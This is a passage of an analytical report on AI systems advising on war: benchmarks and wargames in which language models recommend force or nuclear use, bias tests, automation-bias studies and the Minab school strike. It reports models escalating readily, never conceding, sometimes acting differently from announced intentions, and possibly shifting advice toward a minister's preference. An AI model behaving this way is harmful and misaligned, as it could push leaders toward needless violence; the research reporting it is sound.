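*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 short questions with fixed answers, produced by varying the countries in 400 scenarios. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that sells a chatbot to armed forces. When the only choice was between force and no force, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The result changed little when the researchers counted only the scenarios that all five countries shared. One of the three models, Qwen2, came from China, so the supplier's nationality is not a simple explanation for the pattern.

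In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 long games. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random "accident" in the game made an already extreme move worse.

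The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. Payne found that no model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move they made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of their choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games and every time in games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won three-quarters of its matches with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, staff often add a deadline to a request without thinking of it as information about the crisis, and the deadline could change the advice they get.

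The language of a request can matter as much. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory. In one version the country was going to win anyway, so the strike was unnecessary. Each model answered 30 times in each language, and these are the percentages of answers that recommended a strike in that version for three of the models:

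| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |

Japanese made two of these models more restrained, French had opposite effects on those two, and GPT-5.2 hardly changed. In another experiment, Touchent kept the request in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model recommended the strike in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries associations with victims that English writing often lacks, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

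The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026). It put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, again with different countries in the deciding role. Each model answered every version five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. They chose at least a nuclear threat much more often, from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

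Which country the models advised affected their answers more than any wording the researchers tried. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models had their highest rate for North Korea. Sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

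The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it recommended actual nuclear use, as well as no escalation, more often than any other model.

### What carries over to real advice

As in early studies, models in wargames still escalate readily and seldom back down, models from different suppliers behave differently, and small changes in a request can reverse the answer. Their play has improved, however. The simulated experts of 2024 behaved alike regardless of their character, whereas Payne's models formed distinct and mostly accurate assessments of their opponents, though they misjudged GPT-5.2 badly as deadlines approached.

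The pattern by country also looks different. In 2025 the models recommended force most readily to the United States and Britain, and in 2026 they were least likely to recommend nuclear options to the United States. These results may not conflict, because the 2025 test covered military force in general and the 2026 test covered nuclear threats and strikes. None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

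The percentages depend heavily on how the test is designed. Nuclear weapons appear in most of Payne's games and in under 2% of the answers to the 2026 questions, although both studies tested GPT-5.2. Payne's models played leaders in a contest that one side had to win, whereas an adviser gives advice that other people read before anyone acts on it. Touchent presented the choice as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A ministry that asked directly might get a refusal or a more careful answer.

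Fixed answer options also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their 2026 questions, models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. On arms control they chose it in 14 of 24, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original list did not offer. Most of the other proposals were close to an option on the list.

It is also unclear what the models should have answered. The 2026 test has no human answers to compare with, and experts would disagree among themselves. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) puts eight models through a dispute over Greenland and compares their actions with what states did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This provides a human baseline, but past governments made mistakes, which a model that copied them perfectly would repeat.

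The games are evidence that a model's advice can depend on the language, the deadline or the name of the country, but an integrator should not conclude from them that a model will recommend nuclear threats in 23% of real crises. The ministry's version, with its own instructions and documents, may behave differently from the public model, so the integrator has to test that version.

### Why nobody notices

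Organisations usually discover a bias by comparing advice with results, but decisions about war seldom allow this. Suppose the software warns that a neighbour is about to attack. If the government strikes first, it will never learn what the neighbour would have done. If it waits and the attack comes, the warning was right, but if nothing happens, the warning may have been false or the neighbour may have been deterred when it saw the government's defences go up. The only obvious mistake is a failure to warn of an attack that then happens.

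This one-sided feedback can itself create a bias. After a missed attack, ministers will demand a more sensitive system, and the integrator will have a clear case to learn from. Nobody demands a less sensitive system after an unnecessary pre-emptive strike, because the government believes the strike was necessary. If staff correct only the mistakes they can see, the system will raise more and more alarms over the years.

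Even a clear outcome is weak evidence of how good a single forecast was, as with Rhombus Power's correct prediction of the invasion of Ukraine. Probasco and colleagues compare forecasting an enemy's moves to tossing a coin. Enough tosses will show that the coin is fair, but not how the next one will land. A weather service can check thousands of forecasts against the weather, while a government may face one or two decisions on war in a decade, each against a different opponent and perhaps under a different leader. Even for combat, where data are more plentiful, Probasco and colleagues report that researchers have adequately validated few models that go beyond physics.

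The integrator's own background can also hide a bias. Someone who grew up reading the same newspapers and history books that the model was trained on may find a slanted assessment reasonable. An analyst from the region, or one who reads the local press in the original language, is more likely to object. The bias is even harder to detect because the integrator cannot look inside the model for the assumption that produced it.

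### How many test scenarios are enough

Since real crises are so rare, the integrator has to rely on invented ones. Suppose the system handles 30 test scenarios without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all 30 is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of passing is the solution of:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

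After a perfect score on 30 scenarios, the integrator can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than 9.5% of the time. The same calculation for larger tests gives:

| Scenarios passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 76 | 3.9% |
| 151 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a test finds no failures, three divided by the number of scenarios approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on the system's failure rate. A limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 scenarios with no failures, or 473 with one. Small tests often miss real faults. If a system fails in 2% of cases, a test with 30 scenarios will find nothing wrong more than half the time.

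These figures assume that the scenarios are independent. Ten versions of one scenario that differ only in the countries involved are not independent, because a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. If 300 questions consist of 30 scenarios in ten versions each, and the correlation between versions of the same scenario is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 55 independent questions (300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and the limit is above 5%. For the same reason, Jensen and colleagues treated their 2026 test as 151 scenarios and not as 380,000 answers.

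Computer time is cheap, so the main expense is writing the scenarios. For the 2026 test, two specialists with doctorates in international relations wrote them from the research literature, checked each other's work and had a third person review it. An integrator who wanted 300 scenarios would need about twice as many as that test used. The limit would still apply only to crises that resemble the scenarios, and the next real crisis may not resemble them.

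The integrator must also define what counts as a failure, which is difficult when nobody knows the right answer. Some failures are clear even then, such as citing a report that does not exist, ignoring a confirmed withdrawal of troops, or changing the recommendation because of an irrelevant detail. A test that counts these failures can identify a faulty system, but a system that passes may still give bad advice.

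### Tests an integrator can run

Most practical tests for bias change one detail and keep everything else the same. The integrator should run each version several times and compare the most common answers, because a single changed answer may be due to chance.

*Swapping country names* detects advice that depends on who is involved. The integrator can attribute the neighbour's record to a friendly country, or reverse the roles and ask what the neighbour should do about the government's own troops. Suppose that replacing the neighbour's name with an ally's changes the usual recommendation in 12 of 40 scenarios. If six of these changes are towards force and six away from it, the model is probably just unstable. If it recommends force against the neighbour but not against the ally in 10 of the 12, a bias is more likely, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in only about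 one test in 26.

Even then, the difference may be justified. When the models in the 2026 test advised China, a quarter of the answers the researchers sampled mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The integrator should therefore ask a specialist whether a real difference between the two countries explains the change. Swapping names can also reveal planted text about a particular country, but only if that country is on the integrator's list.

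*Translating the prompt* can show whether advice depends on language. Someone fluent in both languages should check the translation, because a stronger word for "threat" could change the advice by itself. Touchent's experiment suggests that the integrator should vary the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the request. The test does not show which answer is right, so a government would not know whether Japanese had made Claude wiser or merely more cautious.

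*Reordering the options* shows whether the system favors certain positions on the list. This effect was small in the 2026 test's escalation questions, where each of the five positions received between 17% and 23% of answers. It was larger for arms control, where Llama picked the second of two options 65% of the time. Shuffling the order on every run and averaging the results largely removes the effect. The integrator should also add "none of the above" to see whether the list leaves out a sensible course.

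Two further tests follow from the sources of bias and from Payne's games. To test for agreeableness, the integrator can write in one version of a request that the minister favours a strike and in another that the minister prefers to wait. If the advice changes to match the minister's preference, staff should keep such preferences out of their requests. To test for the effect of time pressure, the integrator can add or remove a deadline that has no bearing on the facts.

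None of these tests will find a bias that affects every version equally. A model that overestimates the danger from all countries, in all languages and in any order will pass them all. Comparing models from different suppliers can help, because a bias that comes from one company's data or tuning should show up as a disagreement between models. In the 2026 test, GLM recommended nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE, a difference that a ministry using only GLM would not have seen.

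Agreement between models is harder to interpret because suppliers collect much of the same web text, use similar tuning methods and sometimes train their models on the output of other models. Payne's three models came from three companies, and none ever made a concession. In the 2026 test, seven of eight models were most willing to recommend nuclear options to North Korea. This could reflect the country's actual policy or how English-language writers describe it, and the models' agreement does not help to decide which.

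Suppose three models are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in one case in 1,000. If half of each model's errors come from a flaw that all three share, they will be wrong together in about one case in 20, or 50 times as often. An integrator who tells a leader that three models agree should therefore also say what the models have in common, including the intelligence reports that all three received.

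## Why people over-trust or reject AI advice

Automation bias may lead a minister to believe three models too readily because they agree. A minister who distrusts computers may instead ignore a sound warning. This is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than the alternative. An integrator who tries to correct only one of these tendencies can make the other worse, because a briefing full of cautions about false alarms also leads people to ignore true ones.

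Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Omissions matter a great deal for warnings of war because staff who rely on an alarm may stop looking for trouble while it is silent.

Both tendencies have led to deaths. In 2003 the software of a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the crew instead misread correct data about the aircraft's climb. On either account, better use of the machine's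 output might have saved the airliner.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides some of the best evidence on these errors in a military setting, using a simple identification task. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's, which they could tell from its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training,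 and whether its advice was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least background changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this reading, people with the least background distrust the algorithm, those with a moderate background trust it too much, and those with the most are more balanced.

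The data for the top of this curve come from few people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions on AI fully correctly, and most scored in the bottom third of the index. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the algorithm was often right. Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who had failed every practice round changed their answer after an algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

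In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to an algorithm's wrong answer in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right one.

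| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all easy rounds with an algorithm | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the algorithm was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the algorithm was right, share of all easy rounds with an algorithm | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the algorithm. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the algorithm had been extensively tested as when it was still in training. This difference in testing had almost no effect on the matched public sample.

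The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They knew more about AI, but they were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds correct against 52% for the public. Each round had two possible answers, so the public did barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. Yet in that analysis neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets' lessons on AI, their military training or the kind of person who goes to West Point could explain the difference, but the study cannot separate these explanations. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people.

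The researchers describe the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets were just as averse as the public. The figures are poor evidence for this. The totals match the number of all easy rounds with an algorithm, so they appear to include many rounds in which the algorithm confirmed a first answer that was already right. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because nobody could correct an answer without first receiving advice.

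### What officers trust, and what they do

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for high command. Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology at random to estimate each one's effect on trust, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

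| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

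Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

The results contradict the idea that officers trust any machine they are given. They are weaker evidence about a crisis in which a government has not yet decided whether to go to war. Lushenko presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions and crisis escalation, but the officers imagined a war already under way, and many of the descriptions involved strikes. He argues that the same considerations probably apply at every level of war, and invites researchers who disagree to test this. The descriptions also gave the number of civilian deaths, which an adviser in a real crisis would not know in advance. The trust ratings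 do not show whether an officer would notice a wrong recommendation.

An Israeli study came closer to an actual decision. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used to select targets. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when many bystanders might be harmed and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

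They call the gap algorithm aversion, but a lower approval rate is a mistake only if the software was at least as reliable as the officers. Someone who hesitates before a strike that may kill many civilians could be showing good judgement. The effect of the extra detail is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, it led to more thoughtful evaluation, but in the earlier experiments on explanations, people who received reasons accepted more of the machine's advice whether it was right or wrong.

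In a third military experiment, the advice had no visible effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian trainee officers 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long. In each clip, a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. The trainees' choices were much the same with correct labels, wrong labels or none. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees were confident enough in what they saw to ignore the software. With 81 people, the study could have missed a small effect.

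The contrast with the aircraft task suggests that people rely on a machine when they cannot easily judge for themselves. A head of government is usually in that position, because a neighbour's intentions cannot be observed directly. But high stakes and visible civilian harm seem to make people less willing to rely on a machine, and a decision on war involves both. The experiments therefore do not predict whether a leader is more likely to over-trust AI advice or to wrongly reject it.

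### When a person and a machine do worse together

A person who checks an AI system does not always improve on it, although governments often assume otherwise. Lushenko cites a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone that pooled 106 experiments measuring people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that required a decision. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

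A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows a missile launcher, and is right in a share *a* of cases. An analyst corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but also overturns a share *r* of its right ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If the software is right 90% of the time and the analyst corrects 60% of its mistakes but overturns 15% of its right answers, the pair is right 82.5% of the time. The analyst catches most of the errors and still makes the result worse, because there are nine times as many right answers to spoil. The check helps only if *r* is smaller than *c*(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*. For an analyst who corrects 60% of the mistakes, the limits are:

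| Software is right | Largest share of right answers the analyst can overturn and still help |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 40% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

Automation bias lowers *c*, the share of the software's errors that the analyst catches, and algorithm aversion raises *r*, the share of its correct outputs that the analyst rejects. Aversion reduces overall accuracy more when the software is better. This doesn't justify removing the analyst, because the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. A government might accept a few more missed launchers in exchange for fewer false reports of an attack. For a recommendation to go to war, nobody knows *a*, the software's accuracy, so nobody can say how often an adviser should overrule it.

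In Erskine's policy report, Osonde Osoba argues that organisations can make better decisions by combining people and machines, because the two approach problems differently. He adds that an adversary could also exploit this difference to corrupt the flow of information. The difference helps only if people can tell which cases the machine handles badly.

Newer research suggests that people often misjudge their own performance when using AI. RealKM (2025) describes two studies, with 240 and 452 participants, in which people used AI to solve logic problems from the US law-school admission test. Weak performers normally overestimate their results and strong ones underestimate them, but this pattern disappeared with AI. People who knew more about AI also tended to overestimate their own competence. This seems at odds with Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people with the most AI background deferred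 to it least. Both results could hold, since someone may follow AI advice less often and still be too sure of the final answer.

Integrators know more about AI than most of the people they advise, but they can still trust it too much or too little. Some may have spent a year persuading a ministry to adopt the system, so doubting it would mean doubting their own work. Others may distrust it too much because they ran the tests and vividly remember the failures. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail. The integrator's attitude also affects other people's trust. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they see others doing so. An integrator's confident tone in a briefing can influence listeners more than the error rate on the slide.

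Integrators can check themselves by writing down their own answer before seeing the software's, then recording whether they accepted or overruled the software. After a few hundred vehicle counts or launch reports, the record would show whether they trust the system too much or too little. Forecasts of war will never provide enough cases for this check, so integrators can only hope that habits learned on easier questions carry over.

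### Experts in the loop, or people trained in both fields

In her brief for Erskine's report, Jenny Davis compares three arrangements for decisions on the resort to force. A state could let machines make and carry out the decision, put people with mainly technical skills in charge of the machines' output, or rely on "experts-in-the-loop", such as senior officers and intelligence specialists. She considers only the last adequate. AI increases the amount of information, the speed of action and the scale of the effects, and in her view people need knowledge of the subject to interpret the information and think through the consequences.

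In the preprint of their article, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) instead want integrators who deeply understand both developers and users. An officer who knew the adversary well but had never seen a test report would not qualify.

The two proposals are closer than they sound, because Davis wants governments to provide and require basic technical training for their experts, and Müller and colleagues do not suggest that engineers should judge whether a neighbouring state is bluffing. They differ on how much technical knowledge is enough. Davis thinks an expert needs to understand the logic of AI well enough to use its output sensibly, while Müller and colleagues want someone who could also challenge the developer.

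The experiments give Davis some support. People who were good at identifying aircraft deferred less to the algorithm, and wrong labels did not mislead the Australian trainees. But the trainees ignored the correct labels too, so confident experts can also reject good advice. Her remedy of basic training could increase deference. If the curve in the nine-country study shows the effect of learning, a short course could move a general from the wary end to the middle, where deference was highest. This is only a possibility, because the study compared different people at one moment and did not train anyone.

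The West Point results seem to support Müller and colleagues more, because the cadets had both military and technical education and made fewer errors of commission. But knowledge of AI did not predict who made these errors, and in the law-school studies it was associated with overconfidence. None of these experiments compared an expert, a technician and a person with both backgrounds on the same task, or tested someone whose job was to explain the output to someone else.

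Until someone runs that comparison, the safest arrangement is probably to use both an expert on the adversary and an integrator, working in a fixed order. The expert forms a view first, without the software. The integrator then presents the software's output with its error rates and asks the expert to give reasons for any disagreement. This order keeps the software from influencing the expert's first view, and having to give reasons makes it harder for the expert to dismiss the output out of habit. A small ministry in a crisis may not have the two people or the extra time this requires.

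Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy in Tokyo, warns in his brief for Erskine that training better models must not overshadow educating the analysts who use them. He wants to combine lessons on AI with "futures literacy", which means imagining several possible futures and questioning the assumptions behind each. An analyst with this training might sketch three ways a border crisis could develop before reading the software's forecast, and would then notice which ones the forecast left out. Heng also proposes that Australia give its strategic assessment staff a formal duty to challenge AI-enabled analysis, and that governments make such questioning routine before a crisis begins.

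The evidence supports Heng's emphasis on habits more than it supports lectures on how AI works. According to research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the most effective designs against automation bias make people examine the output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. However, Heng's brief reports no trial of his proposals, and training people to question everything could make them more averse to AI advice as well as more alert. A useful course would therefore include cases in which the software is right and the analyst's instinct is wrong, and would score analysts on both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice.

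### When deference becomes procedure

Training doesn't help analysts who have no time to apply it. Erskine and Davis argue that automation bias becomes much harder to correct once an organisation builds it into its routines, for example by cutting the time allowed for checking predictions before they go to the leader. The cut may look reasonable if the software is usually right, but it affects every analyst, including those not inclined to defer to the software, and new staff learn it as the normal way to work.

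Suppose an office receives 200 AI-drafted assessments a year and gives its analysts an hour to check each one. They find serious mistakes in eight, or 4%. The head of the office decides that finding eight faulty assessments doesn't justify 200 hours of work and cuts each check to ten minutes. The next year the software again makes serious mistakes in eight assessments, but the analysts catch only two. The recorded error rate has fallen to 1%, so the decision appears to have been right, and someone may propose dropping the checks. But six faulty assessments have gone to ministers, and the developer has received two fault reports instead of eight.

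The central point of Erskine and Davis's argument about institutional learning is that the office has lost the information it would need to discover its own mistake. They also expect AI to disrupt the established chains of command and review, to hide steps in the decision because nobody can audit what happened inside a model, and to tie plans to the past because a model's interpretation of the present is based on old data. They call the result "institutional atrophy", a declining ability to reflect and reform. A state in this condition would also respond less to criticism from other states, and so become less likely to respect international limits on the use of force.

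*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The paper also points out that an organisation can cause such errors even when its staff are unbiased, if its procedures require them to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment on individual operators would not detect this. In a separate note on Israel's use of Lavender, the same researchers think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on each target were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

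Speed adds to the pressure. In the war against Iran, software reportedly brought commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. Neil Renic, also writing for Erskine, recommends that governments deliberately keep some slack in decisions on force. A process with no spare time works well until circumstances change, and then leaves people no room to improvise. He suggests virtual-reality exercises that gradually shorten the time for a decision to find when people stop reasoning about it. These could give the head of the office a better basis for setting the time limit than the number of mistakes found last year.

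Others expect organisations to learn more with AI. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, argues in the same report that software could help armed forces connect lessons from many units and adapt faster, before and during a war. He adds that success would depend almost entirely on people, and that forces would first need good measures of whether they are becoming more effective. Osoba says the loss of skills accompanies useful specialisation, since staff who no longer do one task can become better at another.

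These benefits are most plausible where results come back quickly. A logistics unit soon discovers that the software sent the wrong spare parts, even if nobody checked the order. Decisions on war seldom bring such feedback, so checking beforehand could be a government's only chance to learn that the software was wrong. Erskine and Davis's argument is theoretical, and no study has yet tracked whether a ministry checks less as its software improves. A ministry could test this by inserting known errors into the drafts and counting how many its analysts catch, as airports do with images of fake weapons on baggage scanners.

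## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. Staff at US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, had prepared targets with the Maven Smart System, and nobody caught the mistake.

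The Minab strike is the best-documented recent case of people handling AI-supported advice quickly, but most of what the public knows about events inside the headquarters comes from anonymous officials, and by late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. The strike involved choosing a target in a war the president had already ordered, so it is not evidence about how AI affects the decision to start a war.

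### From data to an approved strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. The data-analysis company Palantir has since turned it into a much broader system. More than 100,000 people now use it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Klare describes how Maven worked in Iran. It combined satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Staff could then ask for a list of targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. For each target, the software suggested which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapon, and an officer could click on a proposal to select it. After an attack, the software processed the damage reports and produced a new list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief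 digital and AI officer, said that commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems for this work.

People supply most of the information about a fixed site and are responsible for checking it. A naval base is a *deliberate target*, one that staff choose well in advance. The Defense Intelligence Agency provides a record of what the site is, and officers at Central Command must verify it. According to The New York Times (2026), they should compare an old record with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

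*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes further checks. Military lawyers examine Central Command's target list, which has grown over decades, and reviewers look at each target again one or two days before a strike. If they see something odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The software best able to detect changes to a building therefore runs only after a person becomes suspicious.

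Before a commander decides whether to attack, staff can check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. US doctrine makes this step, called target vetting, optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times article, cites a former senior intelligence official who found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is not publicly known whether Central Command skipped it.

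With Maven, a 20-person team can reportedly process as many targets as 2,000 people did in 2003. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, with roughly three times that many on the opening day. The staffing comparison only measures output, so it doesn't show whether 20 people would find as many mistakes in a target list as 2,000 did.

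### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). It had once been inside the base, but a wall built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. Satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, and the school had a website with photographs of its pupils.

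Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has collected survivors' accounts. The school had begun sending children home because the war had started, but many parents had half an hour or less to fetch them. A teacher recalled that the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there.

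The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary US military inquiry also found US forces responsible. President Trump nevertheless said in March that he thought Iran had done it. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he called the site an active base and did not accept responsibility.

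Estimates of the death toll have fallen since March. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 deaths to the Minab strike and a second strike the same day in the town of Lamerd, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. The mission counted 22 deaths in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab.

| Source of the figure | Deaths | Children |
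|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March, in The New York Times | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, in Gulf News | 168 | Most |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April, in Airwars | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN mission, September, from the totals in Gulf News | At least 156 | Not stated |
| Airwars, October | 157–168 | 123–125 |

Medical staff could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies. The prosecutor lowered the toll from 168 after further investigation, and his figure includes an unborn child. Airwars bases its minimum on victims it could identify by name. The most reliable estimate is therefore about 157, although 175 still appeared in American commentary after Iran revised its count. Most accounts describe two missiles, but a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three.

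### Why the school was on the target list

All the accounts agree that the record of the site was out of date. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent Central Command a record that labelled the building a military target, and officers there used it to produce coordinates. On 11 March, less than two weeks after the strike, investigators did not yet know why nobody had verified the record or whether the agency had newer information. They had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials at that point thought human error much more likely.

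Armed forces made the same kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999 the CIA used old maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade and gave the military the address of the Chinese embassy instead. The resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, also blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They thought AI would probably not have made this error, because it can compare far more images and documents than a person can, and even an internet search would have turned up the school. This is plausible, but it does not establish what Maven did with the record, only what AI could have done if someone had asked it to check.

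Journalists reported in June that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder credits the story to the Los Angeles Times, while others credit Bloomberg. The newspaper probably carried Bloomberg's article, so these are not two independent confirmations.

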